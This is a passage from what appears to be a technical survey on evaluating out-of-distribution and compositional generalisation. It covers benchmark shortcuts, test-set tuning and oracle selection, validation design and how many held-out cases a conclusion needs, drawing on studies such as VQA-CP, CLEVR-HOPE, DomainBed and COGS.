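Newer work has not always followed these recommendations. In *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report 60.2% on VQA-CP, compared with 39.9% for BUTD. They chose three of their settings by comparing scores on the VQA-CP test set, and took their in-distribution scores from VQA v2. Yes/no accuracy rose from 42.5% to 89.1%, but accuracy on questions in the "other" category rose only from 45.1% to 50.4%. Given the mix of questions in the test, yes/no and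 number questions account for more than four fifths of the overall gain. The model may use photographs better, but we would need its score on held-out VQA-CP training data to tell. Their comparison lists the random-photograph method as a competing method, although Teney and colleagues had designed it as a warning.

*Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports 71.3% on VQA-CP, the best result at the time, and uses VQA v2 for its in-distribution scores. Inverted guessing gets 83% of the yes/no questions in VQA-CP right without any visual evidence, yet a survey from the same year, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, still describes the benchmark as forcing models to rely on such evidence.

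A benchmark can also be easy to exploit when its training and test data are too similar. VSI-Bench asks questions about videos of indoor scenes, most of them generated from templates. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same templates to generate 10,000 questions about other scenes and fine-tuned a video model on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Much of what it learned was evidently which answers the templates tend to produce. For example, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2".

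Brown and colleagues recommend that designers look for such patterns before releasing a benchmark. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only language model on four and score it on the fifth, then repeat this for each of the other parts. On VSI-Bench, this training raised the model's score by 17.9 points. On MMStar, whose makers had selected questions that need the image, it added only 5.4 points. A small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark is safe, since a stronger model might find more patterns.

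Brown and colleagues also removed 54% of the VSI-Bench questions, mainly those easiest to guess. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged. But removing questions can create new patterns, and they didn't repeat their check on the reduced set.

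### Looking for the same weakness in CLEVR

A regular relation between the training and test sets gives information about the test answers, whether the test reverses the training pattern or repeats it. The CLEVR splits also have such relations. In CoGenT, the test cubes have only the four colours that no training cube had. A method could rule out every colour it had seen on a cube, which would raise the success rate of blindly guessing a cube's colour from one in eight to one in four. But it would then get every question about a cube's colour wrong on the ID test.

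A program could also exploit the "yes" answers in CLEVR-HOPE's complex OOD test by answering "yes" whenever a question asks directly whether an object with an untrained pair of attributes, such as a rubber cylinder, exists. The designer can prevent this by adding scenes without that object, so that the right answer is sometimes "no".

The designer of any new split can write the simplest program that uses knowledge of how the split was built and ignores the images, then publish its ID and OOD scores next to those of the real models. If the program does well on the OOD test, a model's high score on that test is weak evidence of generalisation.

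## Choosing settings without tuning on the test condition

VQA-CP has no validation set, so nearly everyone who worked on it tuned on its test set and kept the settings that suited its reversed answers. A researcher who wants to avoid this still needs some score for choosing a learning rate, a model size and a stopping point.

### Two ways that selection raises a score

Model selection, like training, transfers information from data into a model, though far less of it. If a researcher trains 20 configurations and keeps the one with the best validation score, the choice carries at most log₂ 20 (about 4.3) bits of information about the validation data. Early stopping also transfers information this way, by choosing among the checkpoints of a single training run.

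A few bits are enough to make a score misleading if the researcher reports the score that decided the choice. Suppose the 20 configurations are equally good and each would get 80% of all possible questions right. On a test of 1,000 questions, some will score above 80% by luck and some below, and the researcher keeps the luckiest. With k configurations, a true accuracy of a and n test items, the winner's score is too high by about

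$$m_k\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of one measured accuracy, here 1.26 points. The factor m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.87 for 20 draws. The winner therefore looks about 2.4 points better than it is. The table gives this excess, in percentage points, for other cases. CLEVR-HOPE's complex OOD test has 15,000 items.

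| Configurations tried | 1,000 test items | 15,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

These figures are for configurations that make independent errors. Real configurations tend to fail on many of the same questions, which shrinks the excess. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 2.4 points to 1.7.

A fresh sample of questions removes this kind of excess, since the luck doesn't carry over, but it doesn't remove the other effect of selecting on OOD data. Suppose two configurations both get 95% on familiar questions, but one gets 80% on rubber cylinders and the other 85%. If a researcher picks the second by its score on half of the rubber cylinder questions, it will get about 85% on the other half too, so the extra 5 points are real for rubber cylinders. But a researcher without those questions would have had no reason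 to prefer that configuration, and its advantage may disappear on the next withheld pair.

### Where the validation data can come from

Keysers and colleagues avoid both effects by choosing settings on familiar combinations only, so tuning uses no information about the unfamiliar ones. CLEVR-HOPE takes a similar approach. It has no validation sets, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues direct users to the original CLEVR data for tuning.

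WILDS provides validation data with its own distribution shift. In the tumour dataset Camelyon17, models train on slides from three hospitals, researchers choose settings on slides from a fourth, and the test slides come from a fifth. This can favour settings that help models generalise to a new hospital, without tuning them to the test hospital. The validation shift only loosely matches the test shift, because Koh and colleagues chose the hospital with the most unusual-looking slides for the test.

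Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set out the options for data that comes from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. They compare three methods:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside some examples from every training domain and picks the model with the best accuracy on all of them together. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
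- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** withholds one training domain at a time, scores each configuration on the domain it missed, and retrains the configuration with the best average on all of the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains are all draws from one larger population of domains.
- **Oracle selection** uses validation data from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark, but they accept that it can be useful for a method that has no selection rule yet. They recommend that every algorithm come with its own selection method, and that researchers label oracle results and state how they limited access to the test domain. In their own experiments, each algorithm could query the oracle 20 times, once for each configuration. They trained every model for a fixed number of steps, without early stopping, and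 used only its last checkpoint.

They applied all three methods to nine algorithms and seven datasets in a testbed called DomainBed. The table shows two of the algorithms. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary training, which reduces the average error. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain. Colored MNIST is one of the seven datasets and consists of handwritten digits whose colours relate to the label differently in each domain. The accuracies are from 2020, in per cent:

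| Selection method | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM is behind ERM under training-domain and leave-one-domain-out validation, and slightly ahead under oracle selection. The reversal comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where the oracle raised IRM's accuracy by 18 points and ERM's by 6. On the other six datasets, ERM stays ahead under oracle selection, at 70.7% against 69.0%. Colored MNIST also accounts for most of the gap between leave-one-domain-out and training-domain validation. Excluding it reduces that gap from 3.2 points to 0.8 for ERM. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so setting one aside for the test and another for validation leaves a single domain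 to train on.

*HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, still follows these rules. It relies mainly on training-domain validation, and it reports oracle results with a warning that they are not a valid basis for benchmarking.

Even when oracle results are labelled, knowledge of the test domain can still affect the choice of settings. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that a researcher can use that knowledge to decide which range of settings to search, then run an apparently clean search within that range. They suggest using the same settings for several test domains, since it is harder to suit three shifts at once than one. In their tests on two large datasets, the oracle's advantage over ID selection ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points with a single test domain, and shrank by between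 24% and 79% when one configuration had to serve two or three.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no rule can choose the better checkpoint from training-domain data alone for every possible test condition. Suppose two checkpoints give different answers to some input. There could be two test conditions that contain only that input, one where the first checkpoint's answer is right and one where the second's is. The training domains look the same in both cases, so the rule makes the same choice, or draws at random with the same probabilities, and can't be sure of picking the better checkpoint in both. The proof allows any test condition, however strange, so a rule could still work when the test condition is related to the training data in some known way. Each method in DomainBed amounts to a guess about that relation.

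### Tuning CLEVR-HOPE models on CLEVR

The original CLEVR data contains every pair of attribute values, including all 29 that CLEVR-HOPE withholds. Tuning on it can show whether a configuration learns to answer this kind of question at all, and whether it trains stably. A learning rate that made several of the pretrained LXMERT runs collapse to about 20% accuracy, for example, would probably cause trouble on CLEVR too. Using the same settings for all 29 splits also prevents anyone from adjusting them to suit one pair.

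A researcher can't use CLEVR to select for systematicity, just as a random split can't test for it, because every kind of object in the validation data also occurs in training. If a model that memorises object types is slightly more accurate on familiar objects than one that recombines attributes, the researcher will choose the memorising model. This could plausibly happen with CLEVR-HOPE, where the LXMERT models that did better on familiar pairs after training on more data did worse on rubber cylinders. A researcher choosing by the familiar score would have kept the version that did worse on the unfamiliar objects.

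It is safe to train a model on CLEVR, find good settings, and then use them to train a new model from scratch on the split without rubber cylinders. It isn't safe to use CLEVR's validation set to decide when to stop training that new model. About two thirds of the validation scenes contain a rubber cylinder, so this is largely oracle selection. The user can instead filter the validation set in the same way as the training data, which would leave roughly 5,000 of its 15,000 scenes, or set aside part of the split's own training data. CLEVR-HOPE reuses some CLEVR images, so the user should also check that no validation image appears in the tests.

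CLEVR-HOPE has enough splits to allow another option. A researcher could set aside a few of its 29 pairs for development, choose settings by the OOD scores on those pairs, and then run the remaining splits once with the settings fixed. The development pairs should be ones that models find hard. "Metal cube" would give some signal, but pairs of colour and shape would give almost none because their gaps are less than a point. The final claim would be narrower, because the settings would favour models that recombine material with shape, which the rubber cylinder test also requires.

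### When familiar data can't tell the models apart

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, argue against tuning on familiar data alone. Their main example is COGS, the dataset that pairs sentences with logical descriptions of their meaning. In the original COGS experiments, a transformer got 35% on the generalisation test. The model was scored on familiar sentences every 500 steps, and training stopped after five checks in a row without improvement. Any reasonable model soon gets almost all the familiar sentences right, so this rule stops training early, when accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences may still be rising.

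Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, and accuracy rose to 65%. They got 81% after also fixing the learning rate, turning off label smoothing (a technique that makes models less confident) and changing how the model scales the numbers that represent words and their positions. They also worked on PCFG, a dataset of instructions for editing lists, which has one test with new combinations of operations and another with longer sequences. These are the accuracies on unfamiliar data from 2021, in per cent:

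| Test | Earlier result | Longer training only | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35 | 65 | 81 |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72 | 87 | 96 |
| PCFG, longer sequences | 50 | 65 | 85 |
| CFQ, MCD splits | 19 | Not reported | 20 |

The gains on PCFG have a different cause from those on COGS. Csordás and colleagues attribute them to training for about 237 passes through the data, up from 25 in the earlier study, and then to changes in the architecture, not to early stopping. On both datasets, scores on familiar data couldn't guide the choice of settings. On COGS, three ways of scaling the representations all scored 100% on familiar sentences but 62%, 78% and 80% on unfamiliar ones.

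They conclude that datasets of this kind need a separate validation set for generalisation, and that without one researchers will compare new methods with unnecessarily weak baselines. They recognise that researchers may overfit to this validation set. Their suggestions include making the test harder than the validation set, so that settings that suit only the validation set will fail, and using several datasets that pose the same problem, some for development and others for testing.

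Of the 46-point improvement on COGS, 30 points came from switching off early stopping. A researcher who decided in advance to train for a long, fixed number of steps would have gained those points without OOD validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also trained for a fixed number of steps in their oracle experiments, though they did so to limit access to the test domain.

It doesn't resolve the issue for the other 16 points, because the familiar scores couldn't have shown a researcher which scaling to use. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it by looking at the generalisation test. Their 81% therefore estimates what a transformer can do on COGS when someone picks the settings using that test, not what a developer without the test would have got. That is the right number for their purpose, which was to show that earlier papers had underrated the architecture.

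Better settings also don't help on every split. The hardest CFQ splits, which have high compound divergence, improved by only about a point, so poor tuning wasn't the main reason for their low scores in 2019.

Anyone who builds an OOD validation set should use it to choose settings by accuracy rather than by loss, the quantity that training minimises. On one CFQ split, both the loss and the accuracy on unfamiliar questions rose as training continued. The loss rose because it grew faster on the questions the model got wrong than it shrank on the others. Stopping at the lowest loss would therefore have produced a less accurate model.

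### Do better selection rules exist?

Scores on a few unfamiliar combinations ought to be a better guide than scores on familiar ones. Camposampiero and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the training records of more than 3,600 image models, each trained with some pairs of attribute values withheld. For each run, they chose a checkpoint by accuracy on familiar combinations, then again by accuracy on one withheld combination that wasn't in the test. They compared the test accuracy of both choices with the best test accuracy the run reached at any time.

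Choosing settings by their scores on familiar combinations (ID validation) fell 9.3 points short of the best accuracy on average, and choosing by scores on the withheld combination fell 10.0 points short. A weighted mix of the two scores did no better than familiar combinations alone. ID validation was usually the better of these selectors, but it was still a poor one.

The 9-point shortfall overstates how much a better selection rule could gain, because the comparison is with each run's highest test score, which is partly due to chance. The single combination withheld for validation also represented the test combinations poorly. On photographs of a robot arm holding objects, ResNet-18 averaged 31% on the validation combination and 46% on the test combinations, while on rendered cars it averaged 68% on validation and 52% on test. The result is therefore evidence against validating on one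 combination, but it doesn't show how well validating on ten would work.

Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, used a larger mixture. The models answer yes/no questions about which room a person in a short story is in, and each is assembled from small trainable parts, one per word, connected according to the grammar. Earlier work by Duneau and others had found that validation data like the training data was an unreliable guide. The new validation set had two halves, one with the harder training examples and the other with some of the easier test examples. Duneau chose the checkpoint with the best value of

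$$\big(1 - 2\max(0,\ \text{acc}_A - \text{acc}_B)\big)\,\text{acc}_A$$

where acc_A is the accuracy on the familiar half and acc_B the accuracy on the unfamiliar half. A model with 95% and 80% gets 0.67, and a model with 85% on both gets 0.85, so the rule prefers the less accurate but more even model.

Because half of the validation data comes from the test distribution, this is partly oracle selection, and the resulting scores are somewhat inflated. Even so, the non-linear neural model did no better than random guessing on new combinations in the systematicity test. A selection rule can only choose among the checkpoints that training produces, so it cannot help if none of them can recombine the parts.

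Another possibility is to keep to the training data but use it more cleverly. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, did this in stages:

1. On two image benchmarks, Zaveri measured how each of 64 configurations did on the test domains as well as the training domains, and used the results to design a selection rule.
2. The rule keeps the 16 configurations with the best scores on familiar data. It then picks the one that does best on training domains left out in turn, after subtracting a penalty for uneven results.
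3. Zaveri fixed the rule and applied it to two benchmarks that had played no part in its design, with 14 test domains between them.

The rule scored 0.1 points higher on average than ordinary validation on familiar data (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). It did better in five of the domains and worse in nine, gaining 2.7 points in one and losing 4.3 in another. By construction, its choices always scored at least as well as the ordinary ones on the training domains that it left out.

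The first stage of this design uses test results, which would be oracle selection if the study ended there. Inventing a selection rule is also a form of tuning, so a rule that works on the benchmarks that inspired it needs to be tested on others. If a researcher compares ten selection rules on CLEVR-HOPE and recommends the best, that rule has been fitted to CLEVR-HOPE, even if it chooses settings using only familiar data.

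Liu and colleagues studied a narrower choice, between checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy on the training domains. In 391 of their 540 training runs, at least two checkpoints were within half a point of the best accuracy on those domains. They chose among these checkpoints by how closely the predicted probabilities matched the outcomes. In 360 runs on two benchmarks, this made the probabilities on unseen domains more reliable, but accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to +0.5.

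*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) cites settings in which in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together almost linearly, and others in which they are unrelated or move in opposite directions. Choosing settings on in-distribution data is a good policy in the first case, but researchers often don't know which case applies.

### Learning to recognise the dataset

A common precaution when tuning on out-of-distribution (OOD) data is to choose settings on one half and report the score on the other. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much protection this gives for OOD detectors, which use an image classifier's internal activations to score how unlike the training data each picture is. Benchmarks test a detector on several collections of unfamiliar images, such as textures or plants.

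The measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same quantity as the AUC of the prompt detectors described earlier. Here it is the percentage chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one.

Lee and Kang fitted each detector in two ways and scored both versions on the same images. In the usual way, the fit uses one half of an unfamiliar collection and the score comes from the other half. In the stricter way, the fit uses the other unfamiliar collections and never touches the one that supplies the score. They averaged the results over 11 classifiers trained on ImageNet and six types of classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

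| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, collection held out | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, collection held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant, chosen on the benchmark's validation collection | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| One constant, chosen on the scored collection | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Linear function of 13 summary numbers | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
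| Linear function of all the features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

The last row looks like a great improvement under the usual protocol. On ImageNet, about three quarters of that improvement disappears when the fit excludes the collection used for scoring. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector ends up 6 points worse than one that fits nothing. The difference is larger still for a detector in use. With a threshold that lets through 95% of familiar images, the ImageNet detector appears to miss 5% of unfamiliar images but misses 35% of those from a new source.

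Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, since the fit and the score always use different images. The detector has learned to recognise the collection and not unfamiliarity in general. For a linear fit, Lee and Kang derive the size of the effect:

$$d'_{\text{same}} - d'_{\text{held out}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

Here d′ is the distance between the detector's average scores for familiar and unfamiliar images, in standard deviations. Δ_t is the vector from the familiar images to collection t in feature space, and θ_t is the angle between Δ_t and the average direction of the other collections. If all the collections lie in the same direction, the angle is zero and fitting on the others loses nothing. The larger the angle, the more the usual protocol overstates the result. Across 274 combinations of classifier and input features on ImageNet, the formula's predictions had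 a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured differences.

They also tested what reveals which collection a picture came from. One version of the detector received the picture's distance from each class in a fixed order, and another received the same distances sorted by size, which hides which class is which. Both had the same number of weights to fit. On ImageNet, the usual protocol overstated the AUROC by 8.3 points for the first version and 3.1 for the second. Increasing the number of weights fitted to the same 13 summary numbers from 13 to about 540,000 added only 1.6 points.

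Splitting the rubber cylinder questions into validation and test halves is the same arrangement as fitting on half of a collection. It protects against choosing settings that happen to suit particular questions, but not against choosing settings that suit rubber cylinders. To prevent that, the whole pair has to stay out of the validation data, which is the argument for separate development pairs.

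The second row of the table is reassuring for anyone tuning a single constant. Choosing the constant on the scored collection itself adds only 0.5 points for ImageNet and 1.5 for CIFAR-100. The validation collection is also one of the scored collections (one of five for ImageNet and one of six for CIFAR-100), so the separation isn't complete, but with gains this small the overlap matters little.

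Even a small number of choices can do harm. With only 20 queries, the oracle added 18 points to IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST. The risk depends on whether the available settings change how the model behaves under that particular shift. Changing one constant in Lee and Kang's detectors could do little to favour one collection over another, whereas IRM's settings apparently had a strong influence on whether the model followed colour. A cap on queries is a sensible rule, but the researcher still has to report the gap between the oracle and ID results.

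### Matching the rule to the claim

The right validation data depends on what the researcher wants to claim about the model:

| Claim | Data for choosing settings |
|---|---|
| This model will cope with a shift that its developers couldn't foresee | Familiar cases only, with the length of training fixed in advance, or a clearly different shift |
| Settings that help with some new pairs also help with others | Development pairs that are absent from the final test |
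| This architecture can learn to cope with a shift that everyone knows about | The same kind of shift, or labelled oracle selection with a limit on queries |

The first claim matters for a model in use. Someone who ships a detector or a question-answering system doesn't have examples of the unfamiliar cases it will meet, so a test that lets developers use such examples to choose settings measures a situation they will never be in. The third claim is about capacity. A researcher who wants to know whether transformers can recombine attributes at all needs a result that doesn't depend on a badly chosen stopping point, as the result on COGS did.

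The strength of the evidence from a result depends on how the settings were chosen. If a model chosen on familiar data does well on rubber cylinders, that is strong evidence that it generalises, because the test condition played no part in the choice. If it does badly, the settings may be at fault. With oracle selection, a failure is strong evidence against every configuration in the search, but a success may depend on having used the test condition to choose the settings.

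For that reason, giving both scores is often useful. Suppose a model gets 85% on rubber cylinders with settings chosen on familiar data and 93% with oracle selection, and luck accounts for less than a point of the difference. The architecture can then reach about 93%, but a developer who didn't know the model would be tested on rubber cylinders should expect 85%.

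## How many held-out cases a conclusion needs

Suppose a model gets 85% of rubber cylinder questions right, with settings chosen on familiar data. CLEVR-HOPE's complex test for that held-out pair has about 15,000 questions, enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within about 0.6 points. But researchers usually want to make a wider claim, such as that the model can handle new combinations in general. For that claim, the 15,000 questions count as one case, because more questions about rubber cylinders would not show how well the model handles other combinations. The same type of model got 82% when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues withheld metal cubes instead, and 95% when they withheld cyan cylinders.

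### What 15,000 questions are worth

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) deals with a similar problem in benchmarks that have several questions about one passage of text. If scores within a group are unrelated, every question counts as separate evidence. If they agree perfectly, each group counts as a single observation. Most benchmarks fall between these extremes, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a formula from survey research for working out where:

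$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(n-1)$$

Here n is the number of questions per group and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions.

LXMERT, trained from scratch on 560,000 examples, has a published average accuracy of 90.2% on CLEVR-HOPE's 29 complex OOD tests, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points between pairs. That makes ρ about 0.027 and the design effect about 400. All 435,000 questions therefore provide about as much evidence about new pairs in general as 1,100 questions that each concern a different, randomly chosen pair. The 15,000 questions about rubber cylinders are equivalent to about 38, and adding more can't raise that number because it has already reached its limit of 1/ρ.

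The standard error of the 90.2% is 0.05 points if every question is treated as independent, but 0.9 points if every pair is treated as one observation. Even 0.9 is a little too low, since *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, significance tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also reports that the usual confidence intervals fail on grouped questions, and instead uses a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

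### More pairs or more training runs

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues trained three models with different random seeds for each of the 29 pairs. They report that accuracy on the minimal OOD tests varied by about 25 points from pair to pair. For LXMERT trained from scratch, accuracy ranged from 80.1% for small rubber objects to 100% for several pairs that include a colour.

Which of two models scores higher can change from one held-out pair to the next. On the minimal test for rubber cylinders, Tensor-NMN scored 90.7% and LXMERT 80.4%. On the test for large cylinders, Tensor-NMN scored 88.4% and LXMERT 97.7%. A researcher who had tested only one of these pairs would have concluded that one model was clearly better.

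The 29 pairs aren't fully independent cases either. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues started from five kinds of object, such as the large cyan rubber cylinder, and formed the pairs by taking two of each object's attribute values at a time. Six of the pairs include a cylinder, so anything odd about cylinders affects all six.

Seeds matter much less than pairs on the complex tests. The standard deviation between seeds was at most about 1 point for 25 of the 29 pairs, compared with 4.9 points between pairs. If a laboratory can afford 12 training runs, these figures give the following standard errors for its estimate of average OOD accuracy:

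| Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 pair, 12 seeds | 4.8 |
| 4 pairs, 3 seeds each | 2.4 |
| 12 pairs, 1 seed each | 1.4 |

Some repeated seeds are still necessary because an average can hide failed training runs. The pretrained LXMERT models averaged 69.2% on grey cubes, with a standard deviation of 38.4 points. Those figures fit two runs at about 96% and one collapsed run at about 15%, so grey cubes weren't hard for the model.

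*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* gives a less extreme example, in which an image generator was trained with ten seeds and tested on drawing arrows at angles outside the training range. Four of the resulting models were off by less than 2 degrees, three by 8 to 15 degrees and three by more than 30. The average accuracy of 68% describes none of these groups well.

Testing more held-out cases takes more compute. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimate that their experiments took at most about 32,000 GPU hours with LXMERT from scratch and 66,000 with Tensor-NMN, which they had enough compute to run on only six pairs. Camposampiero and colleagues' orthotopic split needs only one training run, but it is also a harder test.

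### What the average gap hid

Grouping the 29 pairs by attribute diversity gives a very different picture from the average gap of 5 to 6 points on the complex tests. These are the average gaps for LXMERT trained from scratch, in percentage points:

| Attribute diversity | Type of pair | 25,000 examples | 200,000 examples | 560,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Colour and shape | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
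| 16 | Colour and size, or colour and material | −0.1 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| 6 | Shape and size, or shape and material | −0.5 | −8.5 | −9.3 |
| 4 | Size and material | −2.4 | −12.0 | −13.8 |

The gaps in the first column are small because the models got only about half of the familiar (ID) questions right. Between 200,000 and 560,000 examples, ID accuracy rose for every pair, but the gaps at low diversity did not close. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues write that the gap at diversity 6 settles at 7 to 14 points. Their tables give averages on the complex tests of 8 to 9 points at diversity 6 and 13 to 14 at diversity 4.

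The overall average depends heavily on which pairs the designer picked. CLEVR has 72 possible pairs of attribute values, 24 of which combine colour with shape. CLEVR-HOPE includes only 5 of those 24, but all four pairs of size and material. If all 72 pairs counted equally, the same results would imply an average gap of about 3.4 points instead of 5.9.

The model did better on high-diversity pairs, even though it had fewer examples of each familiar combination. The training set contains 23 other combinations when the withheld pair combines colour with shape, but only five when it combines material with shape. The likely explanation is that a model can manage by memorising five combinations, but has more to gain from learning colour and shape separately when there are 23.

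However, the most diverse pairs in these experiments always involve colour and the least diverse never do, so perhaps colour is easy to combine with other attributes. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues checked this by withholding only colour-shape pairs and varying the number of colour-shape combinations in the training data (4, 8, 16 or 24). They trained LXMERT from scratch with three seeds at each level, and the gap was larger at lower diversity. This is good evidence that diversity matters in its own right, at least for colour and shape.

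Attribute type seems to matter too. All ten pairs at diversity 6 had the same number of possible combinations, but their gaps on the complex tests ranged from 4.6 points (large cylinder) to 14.3 (metal cube). The gap averaged 11.3 points for material-shape pairs and 7.3 for size-shape pairs. Camposampiero and colleagues likewise found that some attribute combinations, such as shape and size, were consistently harder for most of their image models. Diversity explains a lot of the variation between pairs, but a designer can't use it to predict a particular pair's result.

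Other results also suggest that variety matters more than volume. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 60% to 80% on unseen combinations, despite perfect scores on familiar ones. Training on up to four times as much data of the same kind reduced the gap but left most of it, whereas adding new combinations helped. Moisio and colleagues describe an earlier result on SCAN, in which adding more verbs to the training commands let models generalise to the withheld verb "jump".

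The diffusion study gives the clearest measure of how much variety is enough. It varied the number of shapes and colours while holding the number of training images at about 15,000. When each shape appeared with an average of two colours, accuracy on withheld combinations was near 40%. With four colours it was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was 100%. Accuracy on shape and count, however, did not improve as the share of combinations grew. Most of the images in that case contained touching objects that the scoring software merged into one.

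### Training on a graded share of combinations

If variety sets the difficulty, a result from one split covers only one level of difficulty. Kapl and colleagues therefore used three training sets, which cover 80%, 40% and 20% of the possible kinds of object. These shares were too easy for Super-CLEVR, a dataset of rendered vehicles, because models handled the withheld kinds as well as the familiar ones. Kapl and colleagues cut the shares to 10%, 5% and 1% for that dataset.

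The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of their larger question-answering model on DINOv2 features. Each number of kinds is the share multiplied by the number of possible kinds of object, which is 192 in CLEVRTex and 2,688 in Super-CLEVR.

| Dataset | Share in training | Kinds in training | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 80% | 154 | 90.9 | 85.4 | −5.5 |
| CLEVRTex | 40% | 77 | 93.4 | 70.3 | −23.1 |
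| CLEVRTex | 20% | 38 | 92.9 | 55.4 | −37.5 |
| Super-CLEVR | 10% | 269 | 76.2 | 68.1 | −8.1 |
| Super-CLEVR | 5% | 134 | 79.0 | 63.0 | −16.0 |
| Super-CLEVR | 1% | 27 | 85.2 | 51.7 | −33.5 |

A percentage means little without the number of kinds it represents. Training on 20% of CLEVRTex and training on 1% of Super-CLEVR both leave a few dozen kinds of object and produce a gap of more than 30 points. Kapl and colleagues suspect that Super-CLEVR was also easier because its objects have many properties, not all of which matter equally for the questions.

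ID scores generally rose as variety fell, because the model had fewer kinds of object to learn. The gap therefore widened both because ID scores rose and because OOD scores fell. Variety also mattered more than the number of images. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied training set as with 40,000 from the middle one.

Kim, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Imagine the Unseen World*, built graded splits into a benchmark called SVIB. A model receives a picture of two objects and has to generate the picture that results from a fixed rule, such as swapping their shapes. The designers make each split in three steps:

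1. Choose a core set, the smallest set of combinations in which every colour, shape and size occurs at least once.
2. Reserve 20% of the other combinations for testing.
3. Add a share α of what remains to the core set, with α at 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2.

Four colours, four shapes and four sizes give 64 combinations. The core set has 4, the test set has 12, and α = 0.6 puts about 33 in training. That is 51% of the total, so α isn't directly comparable with Kapl and colleagues' percentages.

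Kim and colleagues also tried α = 0, where the model trains only on the core set, and every model failed. Even an oracle given the objects' true properties failed, because each shape always came with one colour and one size, so the data did not show which property the rule acted on. The oracle could solve the tasks at α = 0.2 and above.

The shape of the curve can also help locate a problem. In simple flat pictures, a vision transformer's error (a measure of how different two images look to people) fell from 0.233 at α = 0.2 to 0.008 at α = 0.6. In textured 3D scenes it fell only from 0.295 to 0.253, while the oracle's error stayed at about 0.14. More combinations hardly helped there, which suggests that the model's main difficulty was recognising the objects.

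### Does one OOD test predict another?

Replicating across pairs shows whether a result holds for other combinations, but not whether it holds for a different kind of shift. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) investigated the second question with language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested each model on seven other datasets for the same task.

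A better model will tend to do better on every test, so a plain correlation between two OOD scores would be high for an uninteresting reason. Boglioni and colleagues removed that effect by following each model through fine-tuning. For every OOD dataset d, they fitted a curve f that predicts the OOD score at checkpoint t from the ID score, and kept the part that the curve didn't predict:

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{\text{ood}:d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{ind}}), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

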